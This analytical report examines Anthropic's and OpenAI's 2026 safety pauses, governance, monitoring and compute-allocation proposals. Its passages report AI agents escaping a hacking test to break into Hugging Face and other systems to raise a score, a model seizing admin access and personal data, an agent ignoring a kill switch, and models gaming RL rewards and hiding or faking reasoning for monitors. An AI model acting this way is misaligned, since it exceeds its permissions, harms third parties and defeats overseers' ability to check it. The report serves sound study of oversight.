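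Anthropic's old pledge required a pause if a model lacked a safeguard the company thought necessary. Under the new pledge, the requirement also depends on how far behind its competitors are. Anthropic would have to pause if they were a year behind, but could carry on with the same model and the same missing safeguard if they were only a month behind. Amodei has since said that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new condition would rarely require Anthropic to stop unless it counts a few months as a significant lead.

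A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops and a less careful lab takes its place, the world may end up with the same dangerous model and less safety research. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *responsible scaling policy v3*, goes further and calls the new policy better than the old one. It says the old policy did some things really well but had perverse effects that might have grown as models became more capable. Under Powell's model of lobbying, one such effect is that when a failed test can stop all training, everyone who wants training to continue has a strong reason to influence the test. The essay also expresses doubt that either version could keep risks low while compliance was voluntary.

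Critics can reply that a pledge to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and that competition is the main one. Obsolete had asked in 2025 what a commitment meant if a company could go back on it without public scrutiny. Anthropic made the 2026 change openly, which answers part of that complaint. It isn't known whether Anthropic dropped the old pledge just before it would have forced a pause.

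### August and September 2026

That summer Anthropic paused some work anyway, after its models broke into other people's computers. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills with an outside partner, and an error left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version of a model working on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

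On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. The pause on RL environments lasted several weeks and interrupted a capability group's work, at least temporarily. Because the pause was a response to a visible failure, it is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats dangers that have not yet led to one.

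Nine days later, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became national news. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

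Coxon had unusually little to gain from saying this. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left before then, two months before the company sold shares to the public. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he was worried about what would happen as competition increased. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He is therefore a credible witness to the pressure on researchers, but not to any particular decision that went against safety.

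*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The admission is more striking because Hubinger still worked there and had reason to defend his employer. It also gives reason to doubt that more compute or staff alone would be enough, since a safety group without a plan may not know how best to use them.

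Three days after the news of Coxon's resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that progress had sped up since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, and he thought a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

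He also answered an objection he had once shared, that a slowdown is pointless if nobody knows what to do with the time. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one would behave. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

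Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly an employee's access, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators could check whether a lab kept its promises, but the commitment did not require Anthropic to delay any training or give safety research more chips.

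### What investors learned in October

On October 26, Anthropic filed its public prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares. In the section on risks, it said it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and the company's other intellectual property from theft. Anthropic warned that such delays could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors.

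Five weeks later Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who is critical of Anthropic, treats this as the same delay described in the prospectus. That is probably right, because in October the company said it had "recently" chosen to wait, which fits a run due to start in November. But the prospectus mentioned theft, while Amodei also mentioned improving the model's alignment. Anthropic may have added work to an existing delay, or described the same work differently to a different audience.

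The prospectus also helps explain why slowing down is hard for Anthropic. Over 80 percent of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however well the business does. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the share sale brought in another $81 billion. That is enough money to survive a late model, but not enough to stop releasing models for long.

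Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, beyond admitting the evaluators. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says the company claimed it would lose to rivals if it didn't do this. The plan Anthropic gave investors therefore depended on the process Amodei wanted to slow down.

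An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft, the company did acknowledge that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. In a September blog post, Anthropic reported that during one sample week in July, safety work received 6 percent of the compute used for AI R&D and 12 percent of the compute used for R&D that AI systems carried out.

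These are among the few published figures for any lab's safety compute. They cover a single week, Anthropic chose what to count as safety, and no outsider appears to have checked the 6 percent. The week preceded the August pause and the staff moves that followed, so it could serve as a baseline. A second sample from December, using the same definition, would show whether safety's share of compute rose along with the number of safety staff.

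### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's founders arranged to keep control after the share sale. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote all public investors combined on those matters.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to balance profit against the public good. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss Amodei directly but can replace directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no such formal power in 2023 and had to threaten to resign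 when they wanted to reverse their board's decision.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It isn't clear what part the committee or the trust played in delaying the training run. The structure protects founders who want to put safety first from shareholders who object, but it gives safety researchers little help in a disagreement with the founders.

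### The measures of November 30

Amodei published his second essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had delayed the training run and had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders.

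If "dozens" means 50, the two moves add up to about 150 people, or a little under 3 percent of all employees. The share of technical staff would be larger. The moves set back capability work because they took people from the teams that build and run Anthropic's models. Experienced engineers from those teams may also be more useful to a safety group than the same number of new recruits, because they know how to get a change into a training run.

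Some of this work protects Anthropic as well as the public. The company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A stolen model could be dangerous, but the theft would also give a competitor something Anthropic had spent billions to make, so even a company with no interest in public safety would want to prevent it. The staff numbers don't separate security from alignment, so they don't show how much effort went to work that Anthropic had little commercial reason to do.

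The company also adopted an experimental rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security researchers may use the model as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The rule reverses the usual order by giving safety researchers a new model before capability researchers, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what a safety experiment is worth.

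It also gives capability researchers a reason to describe their work as safety, and Anthropic decides where the line between the two falls. For example, a team might want to use the new model to find errors in training data. Removing them might make the next model both more honest and better at mathematics. The team can start at once if it calls this work alignment, but has to wait two weeks if it calls it capability research.

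### How much did Anthropic give up?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can confirm when training starts. The blogger accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outside evaluators could also check the dates. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so evaluators may know that a lab kept a promise without being able to show the public their evidence.

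The blogger's second objection is that Anthropic kept releasing products.

| Date in 2026 | Safety announcement | Commercial event |
|---|---|---|
| August 31 | Pause on some RL environments | |
| September 12 | First pacing essay | |
| September 22 | | Release of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October 26 | Delay listed among the risks | Public prospectus |
| November 9 | | Release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
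| November 19 | | Start of share trading |
| November 30 | Second pacing essay | |

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings often fall near a launch or a financing event, but the timing proves little because the company releases models every few weeks. The releases themselves are better evidence. Anthropic held back some newer models from general release until it could better detect misuse, but the products that earned money in the autumn largely arrived on time. The delayed training run was for a model that could not have earned anything until later.

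ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. He is the main source for both claims, and as a chief executive who has asked competitors to slow down, he benefits if Anthropic appears to have slowed down first.

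Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the second essay, although index funds had to buy them that day. Five weeks earlier, the prospectus had mentioned a delay, so investors may already have allowed for it.

Even a costly delay may do little to reduce danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) tested the measures with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. His median estimate using the model is that delaying pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff can spend the six weeks improving the methods they will use in January.

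Lifland's and Amodei's estimates can both be right, because Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from its next model while the industry reached dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have without the delay. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the company would make a year's worth of its earlier progress in six months, or in seven and a half even if all progress stopped for six weeks.

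The 14-day rule does better in Lifland's model. If Anthropic followed it throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The second delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies to every new frontier model, and each model helps to build the next. These figures are medians from wide ranges and depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Still, they suggest that the 14-day rule matters more than the better-publicised measure, provided Anthropic follows it when a competitor is close.

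Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab. Lifland estimates this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He supports it but thinks it is far too little, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei also wants a law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every frontier lab and a government agency could enforce it. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Washington was much weaker, according to Tech Trenches. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion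 in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft became public in October, six weeks before Amodei's essay. He named no bill that would enact his stronger version.

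## OpenAI: safety evidence as a condition for training and release

OpenAI already had a rule somewhat like the law Amodei wanted. Its Preparedness Framework required it to halt development of any model that reached the highest level of danger until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needed. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development after saying it might have built such a model. The rule was not its only reason, because its agents had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier.

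### Who applies the framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of the three needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

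OpenAI's staff test each new frontier model and put the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The SAG then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which was formed in May 2024 according to OpenAI (2025), oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

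The SAG has little power. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and decide how much to spend on safeguards. They can also make decisions without it, because under the framework the group has no ability to "filibuster". A chief executive therefore doesn't depend on the SAG's agreement as he does on that of researchers who could take a training method to a competitor. The board is formally a stronger check, but in November 2023 OpenAI's directors could not enforce a decision that staff and Microsoft opposed.

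Explicit criteria only partly define the thresholds. Before testing a model, OpenAI sets the scores that would suggest it has crossed a threshold, but the SAG also weighs other evidence. This discretion lets the SAG correct for a bad test, but also leaves room to explain away an unwelcome score.

The framework's Critical threshold for self-improvement may conflict with OpenAI's own research goals. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Chen and Pachocki have described an automated researcher as the main target of their roadmap, so if the capability groups succeed, they may trigger a rule that requires them to stop. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that by September OpenAI's research organisation was already using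 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, though an agent's day may be worth much less than a researcher's.

### The clause about rivals

The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

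Anthropic's 2026 policy depends on how far ahead of competitors the company is, while OpenAI's clause depends on what a competitor has released. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than that competitor would require little if the competitor had no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

The clause was probably still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It isn't clear whether the clause will survive. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of it, but may soon have reason to. Chen said in September that the world had to prepare for deliberately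 misaligned open-source models as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Warnings before the breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to improve their score, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026), and nobody had told them to attack the company.

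Two employees had warned top executives months earlier, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). They wrote in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

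Other employees told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Joshua Saxe, who works for an AI security firm, said OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure".

The reporters saw the two employees' messages, which predate the breach, so the employees did not invent their concern afterwards. The newspaper had less reason to write about warnings of problems that never happened, and without a record of those, nobody can say how often executives should have listened. But OpenAI later confirmed part of the complaint. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which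 a model used tools.

The framework did little to help the employees. It required OpenAI to protect against misaligned models mainly before release or large-scale use inside the company, but these models were still being tested. The employees could say that the testing was dangerous, but no written threshold required executives to delay it.

### What changed after July

OpenAI made the following changes between July and November.

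| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the breach | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Delays to research, with no figure |
| By August 18 | Paused RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until August 28 | Held its largest planned RL run | No figure |
| August | Required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations in which advanced models use tools | About 20% extra compute for the work monitored |
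| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | One release |
| By September 30 | Moved compute from training to safety work | 5–10% of computing resources |
| By November 18 | Required a safety review between stages of development | Slower releases, with no figure |

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new security requirements. A capability group that wanted its chips back therefore had a reason to help the security engineers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects into the new, more secure environments first, so those researchers could resume work while others waited.

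When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After an alarm, the burden of proof is therefore on people who want a test to continue, whereas before July employees who wanted a test to stop had to persuade executives.

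These measures did not prevent another incident. An internal system used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, which led to the September pause, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a condition that is hard for outsiders to check. The company resumed training 11 days later.

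In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced a broader rule. The rule divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

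Reviewers can stop a model more easily while it is still in research. By the time it is ready for release, the lab has paid for the training and the product groups have made plans around it, so they will strongly resist a delay. But OpenAI wrote only that the SAG "may" review these judgements, with oversight by the board committee, so a project could apparently pass a stage without either body looking at it.

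### How much compute moved?

Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, not to OpenAI's total compute. If 100 chips run a model through hacking tests, about 20 more run the systems that monitor it. OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between types of work. RL training needs a lot of inference because a model has to attempt each task before the training system can score it.

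Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring. It isn't known whether the extra compute comes out of each research group's allocation or a central budget. If it comes out of the groups' allocations, a group with 120 chips can use only 100 of them for a monitored experiment. The group would then have a reason to choose less capable models, or experiments without tools, to avoid the overhead.

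Heath reported in August that OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). On September 30, Chen told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so five to ten percent would be 85,000 to 170,000. That is at least four times the estimated amount it promised for superintelligence safety in 2023. If Chen meant a share of R&D compute, which was about half the total, the shift would still be at least twice the promised amount. OpenAI seems to have responded to the breach and the Astra results by moving more compute towards safety within three months than it had promised for a single research problem over four years.

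But monitoring could account for all of Chen's figure, without any extra compute going to alignment research. If a quarter of OpenAI's compute goes to inference that needs monitoring, an overhead of 20 percent would use 5 percent of the company's compute, and if half needs monitoring, it would use 10 percent. OpenAI did say it was increasing the compute it spends on understanding how its systems reason and act, according to The Free Press Journal, but that statement didn't include a number.

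The difference matters because some of the monitoring is needed just to do capability research. When OpenAI trains more models with tools, it has to run more monitors, so safety's share of compute rises even if nobody learns how to make a model behave better. Chen also had reason to give a large number, since he acknowledged that the hacks had happened under his leadership.

OpenAI has been less specific about staff than Anthropic, which said how many employees it moved in November. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delays to frontier research, but it did not say how many people were involved.

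### The rule or the breach?

OpenAI maintained that it was responding to more than the breach. Constantin names a second cause, the August 7 test results for Astra, which was still unreleased. After these tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to Axios, Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

The measures that applied only to Astra are the best evidence that the written threshold made a difference. OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, but required it for other advanced models only during RL training and evaluations. It also imposed its strictest security on all work with Astra, and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August. The breach alone does not explain this stricter treatment, because Astra had not publicly misbehaved.

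The breach better explains the general changes. OpenAI stopped the riskiest research runs immediately after it, before the August 7 results. It then extended monitoring to the kind of testing the two employees had complained about. They had made their argument months earlier, but a release date took priority. They knew little more about the risk by August, but executives now had to answer for a public failure. More disclosures followed, including that OpenAI had waited 84 days to tell the Australian government about a breach of the country's national health-care system.

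Either event might have caused the two-week pause and the delay of the largest run. OpenAI might have responded to Astra's results alone by restricting only Astra, and to the breach alone by fixing its test environments and continuing with the large run.

The framework was also vague about what a Critical model required. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Instead, it let some Astra work continue under stricter conditions and restarted its largest run on August 28. *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September, named Astra the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the test results, though Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

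OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, since it specified stricter safeguards in August. But the halt ends once OpenAI writes a standard, and OpenAI decides whether that standard is good enough. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, 11 days after it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it was still planning the revision. A standard that managers write after a model is finished, with its release on hold, is much closer to a constructed criterion than one they wrote a year earlier.

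### GPT-6.1 Astra

A stronger test of the framework would be a case where OpenAI stopped a model because of a written threshold, without pressure from a public incident. No such case from before July 2026 appears to be public. One may have happened privately, since a company has little reason to announce a product it never released. The framework entitles employees to ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, so some may know of a case that outsiders don't.

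GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest known example. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI later listed it among the models it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

Here a test seems to have stopped a release that the product groups wanted. But the news came eight days after the September 20 incident, while OpenAI's training was paused and the press was watching. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had set the pass mark before it tested the model, or whether it would have applied the same standard in June. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model for months before any of these breaches became public, although it isn't clear that a written threshold required this.

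Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been easier for OpenAI than it appears, because a better model was almost ready. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra.

Chen also told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI would not let itself fall far behind the frontier and wanted to set a norm for the industry. Safety evidence can delay a model by weeks, but his remark suggests that executives would resist a delay that let a competitor get well ahead.

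### A letter that asked for little

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of regulating the speed of AI development. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, whom Infobae quotes from Fortune, the signatories did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible if necessary.

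The letter could attract both executives and junior researchers because it would not take chips from any group or delay any product. Unlike the staff letter that helped bring Altman back in 2023, the 2026 letter made its request to a government and did not threaten the signers' employers. The total includes signers from several companies, so it doesn't show what share of OpenAI's staff signed.

Pachocki's signature may matter more than the total because he helps rank OpenAI's research projects and so can move compute himself, which nobody on the Superalignment team could do. Constantin describes a September 2026 essay in which Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Altman shared the essay and called it important.

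OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier. Pachocki may have thought that one lab slowing down alone would achieve little, and he also had a commercial reason to prefer that everyone slow down together. In November he went further and argued for limiting the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. The clearest sign that he had acted on this view would be a lasting change in the projects he and Chen fund.

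### Doubts about the newest models

On November 24, Axios reported on debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to Infobae's summary, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most capable unreleased models. The sources said that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in RL training, and that some of the newest models show less of their reasoning or produce false reasoning to satisfy the people checking them.

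If the sources are right, the second problem weakens the evidence behind OpenAI's new reviews. A monitor can catch a model much more easily if the model writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI acknowledges this and tests how easy its models are to monitor, both in training and before deployment. But a safety case that relies on a model's written reasoning still depends on that reasoning being accurate and complete.

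The employees did not agree on what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. A third option was to keep future frontier models inside the labs. These options would affect a lab's groups very differently:

| Option | Product groups | Capability groups |
|---|---|---|
| Release with stronger safeguards | Get the new model late | Keep training and using new models |
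| Keep new models internal | Lose the new model | Keep training and using new models |
| Stop training | Lose future models | Lose their main work |

Staff worried about safety would most easily win capability researchers' support for the second option, because those researchers would keep their best tools. That alliance might not last, because product revenue helps pay for the next round of chips. The option also does little about the danger exposed in July, when agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

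OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week before the Axios article, and neither company announced a general halt. The two dozen sources were anonymous, and their accounts show that some employees remained unconvinced after four months of pauses and new rules, but not what share of the staff agreed with them.

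### "Reactive" safety

David Robinson, OpenAI's former Safety Transparency Lead, left after more than three years and criticised the company under his own name in an essay in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware summarises the essay in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Robinson called the company's approach to safety reactive, saying it fixed problems only when they emerged. His examples were the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

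Robinson wanted AI labs to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, where engineers build in redundancy so that no single failure causes a disaster. He wrote that OpenAI and other labs were working with far less redundancy and rigour, although an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any nuclear meltdown.

The order of events in 2026 largely supports him. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the breach and paused training again after a second escape. The restrictions on Astra are an exception, because a test result prompted them before Astra had caused any known harm.

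OpenAI's November policy addresses part of the criticism. It includes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, to learn whether they can before an accident happens. Robinson was asking for precautions like these, though OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards after the breach. The stage reviews could show that OpenAI has become less reactive if they lead it to stop a model before anything has gone wrong, and if it tells the public when that happens.

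Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but he had concluded that OpenAI was moving too fast for this to be realistic. The two employees who warned executives before July had received a similar answer, that the tests could not wait.

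## Proposals to fix and audit the share of compute for safety

OpenAI's safety researchers got only as much compute as executives chose to give them, even after the company publicly promised 20 percent. An outside rule could set safety's share before teams bargain over it. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argued in *Science* that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D budgets (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A third of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute would have been about $1.7 billion, more than four times the estimated yearly cost of the compute it had promised to superintelligence safety.

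The few public figures suggest that labs are well short of a third, but each figure measures something different.

| Figure | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: 6% | All research it classed as safety | Compute for AI R&D |
| OpenAI, September 2026: 5–10% | Compute moved from training to safety, including monitoring | Computing resources |
| OpenAI, 2023–24: 1–2% | The Superalignment team only | All compute |

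Anthropic's figure is the closest to the measure Bengio and his co-authors had in mind. It covers July 13 to 20 and includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety's share would have had to be five and a half times as large to reach a third. The company points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model, so safety's share of staff or money could be higher. But researchers also plan experiments around the compute they expect to get, as the Superalignment team apparently had to.

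Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if labs coordinated on slowing down. Outsiders could compare figures across labs only if every lab counted compute the same way.

### Logging, classifying and publishing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a method for slowing capability research by limiting its share of a lab's compute. The method is meant to let outsiders check that the lab has kept to the limit.

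A lab would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours used, the code and the data. It would also list any jobs or AI agents the job started and any agent that started it, so an auditor could trace a chain of experiments back to its origin even if agents had launched most of them. For customer use, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of it was used in training. The lab would keep transcripts except where it had agreed not to retain a customer's data.

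Next, the lab would convert its mix of chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. The lab would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held as spares or not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, only one of them from a lab that is slowing down. The other lists 64 percent for capability R&D and 2 percent for customer use that feeds into training, which presumably make up the 66 percent in their comparison.

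| Use of compute | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else | 15% | 29% |

In the first column, "everything else" consists of 4 percent for systems that check for misuse, 4 percent for non-capability R&D and 7 percent idle. Between the two columns, the share for capability research falls by 46 points and the share for customers rises by 32, which leaves at most 14 points for safety work. A lab could meet a 20 percent limit on capability research by giving customers all 46 points, so a rule meant to support safety research would need a separate minimum for it. However, the limit would give product groups a reason to side with safety groups, since both could gain chips.

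The lab would publish its shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and an account of anything the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they use. A disguised capability project that takes 1 percent of the compute in this category would have about a 26 percent chance of appearing in a single report, and a 98 percent chance of appearing at least once in half a year of fortnightly reports. Splitting it into ten smaller projects would not make it easier to hide from the sample, because together they would use the same compute. A reader would still have to recognise from a short description that the project was in the wrong category.

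Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the disclosure where a false statement carries a penalty. They would start with the safety frameworks that labs publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later use financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive and board facing legal liability to check the numbers much more carefully themselves. But executives could still lie, or staff could mislabel work without telling them.

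Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version of their system is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to exploit its loopholes, for example by running experiments on chips left out of the accounts. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, but no lab appears to have tried the full system.

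If the 6 percent refers to total compute, it is much smaller than a fall from 66 to 20 percent, but larger than the 4 percent allocated to non-capability R&D in the first example. An auditor could therefore confirm that a lab had sharply slowed capability research, but might not be able to tell whether it had doubled its safety research.

### What counts as capability work?

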